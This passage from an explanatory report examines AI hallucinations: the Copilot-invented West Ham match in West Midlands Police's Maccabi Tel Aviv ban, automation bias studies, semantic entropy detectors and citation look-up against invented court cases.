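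In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepts that Chief Constable Guildford did not mislead MPs on purpose. Nobody had authorized the use of Copilot, and the staff who knew about it did not at first tell him. But MPs had asked directly about AI on 1 December, and by 6 January others in the force knew that Copilot had been used. The committee criticized Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

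### What the invented match contributed to the ban

The invented match probably had little effect on the decision. When the gold meeting heard about it on 17 September, the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's fans. The force changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police commanders, who described the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. A review by the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, called that information the "tipping point". The sentence about West Ham mentioned no trouble, only a date, an opponent and a competition.

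The police's written report can't have been the basis for the original decision, because it came eight days after the advisory group settled on the ban at its meeting on 16 October. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed recordings of the group's meetings and found that the police did not mention the match at that meeting (Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police, describes the report as having "underpinned" the ban (IOPC (2026)). The report could have helped to keep the ban in place, because the group's chair had promised to use it to reconsider the whole question.

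Cooke adds that the commanders would already have had the report's errors in mind when they recommended the ban. This is plausible for the West Ham match, which had been in the tactical plan for weeks. Even so, Guildford seems about right that this one item had "no material impact".

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. On 10 October, six days before the ban, the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter that included some AI-derived material. The chair had asked for a clearer rationale, and the letter described people being thrown into the river and disorder aimed at Muslim communities. The committee did not specify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model influenced the decision.

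Cooke's inspectors compared the written report with Dutch official reports and with what the Dutch commanders told them:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed over several days | The Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
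| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

At least some of these errors seem to have come from people. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the total needed over three or four days. The Dutch commanders remembered mentioning 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. Lord Mann thought that the figure of about 500 fans came from adding about 400 people who had been in a casino to a group of 50 to 70 in the street. If so, a ban on Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the report but left much of the exaggeration.

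### The force's other failings

Cooke mainly criticised the police for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The police overstated Maccabi fans' part in the Amsterdam disorder. They also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against the visitors. Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, told the Commons that the police did not pass this on to the advisory group (Hansard, 2026).

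Other failings had even less to do with AI. The force consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away the handwritten notes of the call, so nobody can now establish what the Dutch commanders said. In public, the force blamed the ban on the behaviour of Maccabi's fans and left out the risk that others posed to them. Senior officers also failed to declare a critical incident, a step that should have brought closer scrutiny. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

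The ban was never reversed. Maccabi did not take up its tickets, and the match went ahead without the visiting fans. On 14 January 2026, the day of Cooke's letter, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Journal's *UK's West Midlands Police admits ‘mistakes made’*. The chief constable stepped down that month and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

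In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

### Why nobody caught it

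According to the account Guildford gave in January, an officer searched the national football policing system for Maccabi's earlier visits, found nothing, and turned to the internet. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, asked why the officer had not stopped there. Police forces file reports on that system only when something notable happens, so an empty result could mean that Maccabi had never visited, or that it had visited and its fans had behaved well. The officer seems to have treated the empty result as missing information.

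A fixture list doesn't have this ambiguity, because it covers every match. It would have shown West Ham playing Olympiacos on that date, which rules out a match against Maccabi. A rule-based verifier that relies on a look-up therefore needs a complete list before it can treat a missing entry as proof of an error. A telephone call would also have exposed the error. Bradley suggested that the force could have asked London's Metropolitan Police how the supposed match had gone.

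When Kohler asked why nobody had made that call, Guildford answered that the item was "irrelevant". Irrelevance is a poor reason to leave an item in an intelligence report, but it may well explain why nobody removed this one. Readers of a long document tend to question mainly its contentious claims, and this one looked like background. Confirmation bias is a weaker explanation here than for the Amsterdam claims, because the match was added to the plan while the force still intended to let the fans in.

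The way the force handled the report made a check less likely. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare the report. The advisory group, which might have objected, relied on the police for its facts. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group should have pressed harder, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

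Several people reading the same document provide much less protection than their number suggests, because each may assume that someone earlier has checked it. If four readers looked for an error independently, each with an even chance of noticing it, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. If they rely on earlier readers instead, the later readings add almost nothing. Nobody in this chain appears to have had the specific job of confirming that the match took place.

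### Automation bias and experiments on human review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It describes the start of this case, when the intelligence manager passed on Copilot's answer without confirming it. It describes the later stages less well, because the advisory group did not know that the sentence came from a machine and trusted it as part of a police document. Similarly, when lawyers filed court cases invented by a model, their professional standing made the errors more credible.

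Experiments can measure the bias more cleanly, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

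Physicians who saw the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21. Since half the cases contained no planted error, the loss on the cases that did was presumably closer to 28 points.

That figure overstates the harm done by bad advice alone. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap reflects the loss of useful help. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether the course helped. But 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, even though the physicians had reference works at hand and did not have to use the model.

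Long experience in the subject seems to offer more protection, though only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

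Showing people a model's sources can help too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. This benefit depends on people looking at the sources and on the sources being informative. Fan and colleagues found that models with web search often cite real pages that do not support the claim. A link to a respectable site may still reassure a reader who does not open it.

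Sources would also have helped in Birmingham only if they had stayed attached to the claim. Copilot's user could have followed any links it gave, but an officer reading the tactical plan weeks later needed to know that the match came from an AI search and that nobody had confirmed it. The inspectorate's full report of September 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the material. It also calls on chief constables to set up robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work.

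Declaring AI use would have given later readers a reason to be suspicious. A general duty of "human verification" is less certain to work, because the trained physicians and experienced radiologists often accepted bad advice. The duty would be stronger if it specified the check, such as finding every cited match in an official fixture list, and required the checker to record the result.

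## Detecting errors from a model's own uncertainty: semantic entropy

The officers who read about the West Ham match had no warning that it was doubtful, because an invented fixture reads just like a real one. Repeating a question to the model can sometimes provide that warning, because a model tends to give the same answer when it learned that answer well and different answers when it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Any one of them could pass for a fact, but seen together they are obviously guesses. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement without a database or written rules.

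### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to catch what they call confabulations. They use the word more narrowly than most writers, to mean wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

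The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group.
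3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it, then scaling the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

When a company hides its model's token probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group can stand in for *p*(*c*). Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. If nine answers share one meaning and the tenth differs, *H* is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If the answers split 4, 3 and 3, *H* is about 1.09. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different meanings give about 2.30. An operator who set the threshold at 0.6 would release an answer when the split is 9 to 1 and withhold or flag it when the split is 4, 3 and 3. The calculation doesn't measure whether any group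 is right, so the nine matching answers may all be wrong.

Older measures compute entropy over exact wordings, so they count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Step 2 avoids this, but its grouping can be too fine. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the day, so the method split them into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

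### The original tests

The 2024 tests used six models that are now very old: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered each question from memory in a single sentence, and GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers.

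Farquhar and colleagues measured error detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691. P(True), in which the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its main answer is true, scored 0.698. A classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity scored 0.687.

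To see what 0.79 means in practice, suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that accepts 90% of correct answers then also accepts about 56% of wrong ones. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, about 6.4% of the accepted answers are still wrong. A stricter threshold that rejects half the correct answers would lower that share to about 2.7%.

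Farquhar and colleagues point out that 0.790 understates how well the method finds confabulations, because the tests counted every wrong answer, including those a model gives consistently. But both kinds of error harm a person who relies on the answer, so the overall figure is the relevant one for a high-stakes decision.

Longer answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. This worked better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, although P(True) did slightly better once the system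 rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

SelfCheckGPT, a related method from 2023, also compares a main answer with other samples. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, describe a version that measures how well the main answer's wording fits that of the samples. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models, abstaining when two answers disagree, is the simplest form of this idea.

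### Cheaper signals

Sampling requires five to ten times as much computation per answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate semantic entropy from a single answer instead. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Kossen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from one hidden state whether ten samples would show high or low semantic entropy. Training the probe requires the ten samples, but nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. The probe works almost as well on the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question before generating any of the answer.

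In a test of whether the probe was tracking uncertainty and not some quirk of the questions, Llama 2 received each trivia question with a passage containing the answer. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, even though its training had included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared their semantic entropy probe with one trained on labels of right and wrong answers. The two did about equally well on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar kinds the semantic entropy probe scored 2 to 11 points higher out of 100, depending on the model and the length of the answers. It still did worse than full sampling, and it requires access to the model's internals.

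*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only token probabilities. Its score combines the average and the peak uncertainty over the tokens of one answer, after comparing each with the uncertainty typical of correct answers. Across ten models and eight question sets, it did about as well as semantic entropy and most other methods that need several samples. The researchers built and tested the score on the same answers, so the results may overstate its accuracy.

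Their comparison gives more reason to doubt semantic entropy than to trust the new score. On answers by GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy scored 0.53 to 0.65, depending on the question set, and the version that counts answers scored 0.55 to 0.68. Perplexity, an old measure of how improbable an answer's words are according to the model that wrote them, scored 0.60 to 0.75 and beat both versions on seven of the eight sets. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, labeled the answers right or wrong, and its errors could have pulled every score toward 0.5, but they would not easily explain why perplexity came out ahead.

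### How grading flattered some detectors

A detector's score depends on how researchers decide which answers were wrong. Many studies used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and treated low overlap as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) shows that this favors detectors that respond to length. Only a small proportion of the words in a long answer match a short reference, even when the answer is correct. In the paper's tests, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently counted as hallucinations, so a detector that mostly picks out long answers appears to pick out wrong ones.

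Janiak and colleagues regraded the answers of two open models, Mistral and Llama, using GPT-4o-mini. On 200 answers chosen to include many disputed ones, its grades matched human grades far better than ROUGE's did. With the new grades, the score for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Google queries fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Averaged over three question sets, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

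Semantic entropy therefore held up comparatively well, and the 0.790 in the original tests did not depend on word overlap. (Kossen and colleagues did use word overlap to grade short answers, where it does less harm.) But Janiak and colleagues also tested the average length of the sampled answers as a detector. Because wrong answers tended to be longer, length alone came close to semantic entropy when the prompt included example answers, scoring 0.72 against 0.77 for Llama and 0.71 against 0.73 for Mistral.

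### When the model repeats its mistake

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that if all ten answers make the same false claim, *H* is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar acknowledged this when the method came out, telling the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the Ds in its own name come close to this case. The model gave only two different answers, so the entropy was at most 0.69.

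How much this matters depends on how often a model is consistently wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a classifier trained on labeled answers to predict from the model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly. The AUROC scores on trivia were:

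| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

A large share of Qwen's answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero, and many of those were wrong, even though the AUROC of 0.844 looks good. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions get an entropy of zero and the model is wrong on 60 of them. No threshold can separate those 60 from the other 340, so even the strictest setting leaves 15% of the released answers wrong. This problem has little effect on the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, including those that are easy to rank.

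Phillips and colleagues tested the detectors as an operator would use them. They chose a target error rate, used one batch of questions to set the threshold for releasing answers, and measured the error rate among the answers released on another batch. When Ministral answered biomedical questions, the entropy-based methods could bring the error rate down to 15% only if the system declined to answer nearly all of them. When they set a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

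Adding the correctness probe helped in most cases because it gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. The clearest exception was full semantic entropy on the medical exam questions, the hardest set, where the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. The experiments covered only small models and short answers, and larger models may fail in other ways.

### One false claim after another

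Within a long answer, as in a conversation, one false claim can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, using answers that mixed true and false claims. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Chakrabarti argues that a model's own uncertainty gives little warning of these later errors. The argument compares the probability *p*_M that the model gives each possible next token with the probability *p*_O that a larger model gives it. With δ = log *p*_M − log *p*_O, averaged over the tokens that the smaller model might pick,

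$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is large when the two models disagree much more about some tokens than about others. At the start of a false claim, both the risk and the smaller model's own uncertainty jump. The uncertainty falls halfway back within a single token, but the risk takes three to five. By definition, nobody can compute the risk from the smaller model's probabilities alone. This doesn't prove that detectors fail, since a model's uncertainty might still track the risk closely enough to be useful.

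The detector test is more direct evidence. A version of Claude with web search labeled the claims in answers by four Qwen3 models. Chakrabarti then took each false claim and sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy of those three groups was the claim's score:

| Model size (parameters) | First false claim in a run | False claims directly after it |
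|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The signal was about 30% weaker for the later claims (10,900) than for the first ones (2,858). However, the test gives no scores for true claims, so it can't show how well the detector would tell true from false. Also, if a model invents a detail that none of the other 25 answers mentions, all 25 go into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero. A low score may only mean that the other answers covered different topics. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their biography experiment by asking specific questions about each claim. Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detectors directly, and the result is best read as a warning about long answers.

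### Information that the generator lacks

The 2026 results strengthen the case for checks that use information the generator lacks. More samples show more precisely what a model tends to answer, but they don't expose an error that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) adjusts the probabilities of the sampled answers for their instability and reports better detection across 116 experiments, but its method has the same limit because it still uses only the model's own output. The same caution applies to agreement among several translations of a sentence into logic, a technique discussed later for company policies.

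Both of the 2026 remedies use information from outside the generator. Phillips and colleagues trained their correctness probe using reference answers. In another experiment, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside the generator to steer it away from tokens on which the two models showed unusual disagreement. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% in six models. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results and describes the reduction as an upper limit. A larger model may also make some of the same factual errors as the generator, so a reliable list is better where one exists.

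*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and presents it as one of several layers of protection. Hospitals could reasonably use it to stop suspicious answers, but a low score is not enough to approve an answer, because Phillips and colleagues found many confident errors on biomedical questions.

### Questions that no rule covers

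Uncertainty signals are useful because they can be applied to questions for which nobody has written a rule or compiled a list, which include most of what people ask a chatbot. Semantic entropy can score a new question without any labeled examples. Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* paper, told the University of Oxford that the extra computing is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

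Datta and colleagues found some evidence that these signals remain useful where the models themselves do badly. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on factual and academic questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text, but the detectors' accuracy often fell several times less. Detectors that used the model's internal activity did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. But they were trained on labeled answers, and did poorly in other languages when those labels were only in English. The best detectors needed no rules, but someone still had to mark answers as right or wrong in each language.

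Kossen and colleagues note that a system can combine uncertainty signals with outside evidence. It could send every high-entropy answer to a search tool or a person, and look up every citation, date or dose that a reliable list covers. It should do these look-ups even when entropy is low, because they can catch confident errors that entropy misses. Confident errors on questions that no list or rule covers would still get through.

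## Invented court cases and citation look-up

American lawyers cite a past decision by its name, the volume and page where it appears, the court and the year. Anyone with a case database can check these details in seconds, so invented decisions should be among the easiest hallucinations to catch. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known example, didn't catch them. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two of the lawyers for filing a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had kept defending the decisions after their opponent reported that the cases did not exist. Castel replied that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

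### Counting the known cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such decisions in a database in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

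Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although the database includes some judicial decisions in which AI use remains unconfirmed. Entries typically involve invented citations, but the database also covers other kinds of AI-generated argument.

The database is incomplete even as a list of errors that courts have noticed. It depends partly on referrals, and Charlotin told Robert that its American coverage is strong because court information is easier to get in the United States. Vaquill AI (2026) found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were American, which may reflect open records as much as careless lawyers. In early June, when Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, the research platforms Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings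 about unverifiable citations to 889 and 797 decisions respectively, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These three counts, taken in the same week, cover much the same thing, yet the highest is about a third above the lowest.

None of these counts measures how often AI gets the law wrong. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher. Researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings to find an error rate.

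The quarterly count fell from 462 cases to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered". The decline is probably real, but the latest figures will rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter, so some of them must belong to earlier quarters.

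A falling count may also mean that the errors have become harder to spot. In February, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi said that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

A brief can also misstate the facts of its own case. Oscar Renee Sandoval received a life sentence in New Mexico in 2025 for murdering the mother of his children. His appeal lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT case materials that included a computer-generated trial transcript, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

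The resulting brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists a man who supposedly received threats from the defendant; his wife, who supposedly described those threats; and a woman who supposedly described the gunman's clothes. The brief also misrepresented two decisions of the New Mexico Supreme Court, which was hearing the appeal.

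Aarons admitted signing and filing the brief without verifying its facts or law. In September 2026 the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. Aarons told Reuters that it was an honest mistake and that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. Sandoval now has a public defender, and his appeal is still pending.

A case database would have been little help here. The two misrepresented decisions are real, so a look-up would not have flagged them, and no case database lists the witnesses at a particular trial. The trial transcript does list them, and searching it for the surname of each witness named in the brief would have taken a few minutes and exposed all four invented witnesses, unless a real witness shared a name with one. A computer-generated transcript may misspell names, so the search would probably have flagged some real witnesses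 too, but a lawyer could quickly check those. The false testimony attributed to real witnesses is harder to find, because the names match and someone has to read what each person said.

### The opponent as a check

Courts have traditionally left much of the checking of citations to the other side, which has good reason to do it, but this doesn't always settle whether a case is real. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a California appeal in which one party complained that two cases cited against him were invented. The opposing lawyer replied that both were "valid, published precedents", blamed his failure to find them on his "incompetence", and supplied fuller references, including 34 Cal.3d 926 for *Marriage of Twigg*, a case that did not exist.

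The check is weaker still when both sides rely on AI, because an invented case can get past both of them if each uses a model to read the other's brief. Amir (2026) reported in June, in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, that a judge removed lawyers from a dispute after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

Lawyers can also cite invented cases without setting out to use a chatbot. A senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from early November that traces the precedent to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule that lawyers look up every citation would cover a case like this, but a rule that applies only when they "use AI" could easily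 miss it.

### How citation look-up works

Citation look-up is the simplest rule-based verifier in common use. A program finds each citation in a brief and compares it with a database of real decisions. For example, it could check a citation from a Delaware brief of January 2026, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, 2002 WL 982419 (Del. Ch. May 3, 2002). The brief cited it for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve".

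1. *Extract the citation.* The program looks for a pattern, here a year followed by "WL" and a number, and picks out 2002 WL 982419. It also takes the party names in front and the court and date in the brackets behind.
2. *Normalize it.* Lawyers space and punctuate the same reference in different ways, so the program converts each part to a standard form. "Del. Ch." becomes Delaware Court of Chancery, and the date becomes 2002-05-03.
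3. *Query the database.* "WL" numbers belong to Westlaw. A database that doesn't hold them has to search by name, court and date instead.
4. *Compare the details.* The names, court and date of the decision found match those in the brief, so the case is real.
5. *Match the quotation.* The program searches the text of the decision for the quoted words. They are not there, so it flags the quotation.

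Comparing the details matters because an invented case name can carry the volume and page numbers of an unrelated real decision, and a program that checked only those numbers would accept the invented case. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same citation.

Checking case names alone is not safe either. One of the invented cases in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, supposedly a 2018 decision of a federal appeals court. A trial court in New York decided a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* in 2008. Because the two names start alike, a program that tolerates typing errors and shortened names might accept one for the other unless it also compares the court and the year.

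Matching quotations is harder than it sounds because lawyers may alter them if they mark the changes. The line from *Mata* about fake opinions begins with a capital letter in Castel's ruling, and a Delaware judge who later quoted it mid-sentence wrote "[a] fake opinion". A program that required an exact match would reject this correct quotation. It therefore has to ignore changes of case inside brackets, split a quotation at each ellipsis, and look for the pieces in order. Each allowance raises recall, the share of correct quotations accepted, but makes false approvals slightly more likely, such as approving a quotation in which an ellipsis replaces the word "not".

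The database also has to be free of invented cases. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. Within days they removed the text, added disclaimers and showed the opinion only as an image. Both now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss invented citations, and they do not link those citations.

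Free Law Project, the American non-profit that Hicks writes for, already offers free versions of this check through CourtListener, its public case collection. The Citation Lookup tool looks up only the first citation in the text a user pastes in, so if someone pastes in a whole brief and a real case appears, the other citations are still unchecked. Developers can check a whole brief at once through a separate interface, which compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it cannot find.

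### What look-up catches and what it lets through

Legal hallucinations divide into nonexistent cases, real cases with invented quotations, and real cases that do not support the claim. A ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) has examples of the last two. A man representing himself had quoted *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* as holding that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is real, but it concerned an arrest warrant for contempt, and the judge could not find the quoted sentence in any case, in Delaware or elsewhere. The man had also cited *Terramar*, another real case, for a point about discovery (the pre-trial exchange of evidence), but that case did not involve discovery.

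| Error | Example | Look-up and comparison | Quotation match | Reading the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | *Varghese* | Catches it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Real case, invented quotation | *Deutsch* | Approves it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Real case, unsupported claim | *Terramar* | Approves it | Nothing to match | Catches it |

The plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in a Delaware court, filed the *Perconti* brief on 22 January 2026. Their lawyer had used an AI tool to revise it. On 27 January the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day.

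In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Will (2026) found that the correction had merely deleted the quotation marks and kept the false statements of law. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the idea about fiduciaries, although that decision concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea. An automatic quotation check could have caught the misstatement while it was in quotation marks, but it would approve the corrected sentence because there is no longer a quotation to search for.

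The plaintiffs' lawyer then wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Citation look-up can test only the first claim. The judge also rejected a complaint that the defendants should have raised the errors privately first, because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

On 13 November the court ordered the lawyer, Richard Rollo, to pay $2,500. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading its trial of an AI search tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge spared the firm a penalty because of its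 precautions, although they had not led anyone to compare *Perconti* with the sentence that cited it.

Other filings contain the same mixture. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor whose pleading contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, and who then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. Some corrections fail even the basic look-up. According to Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them.

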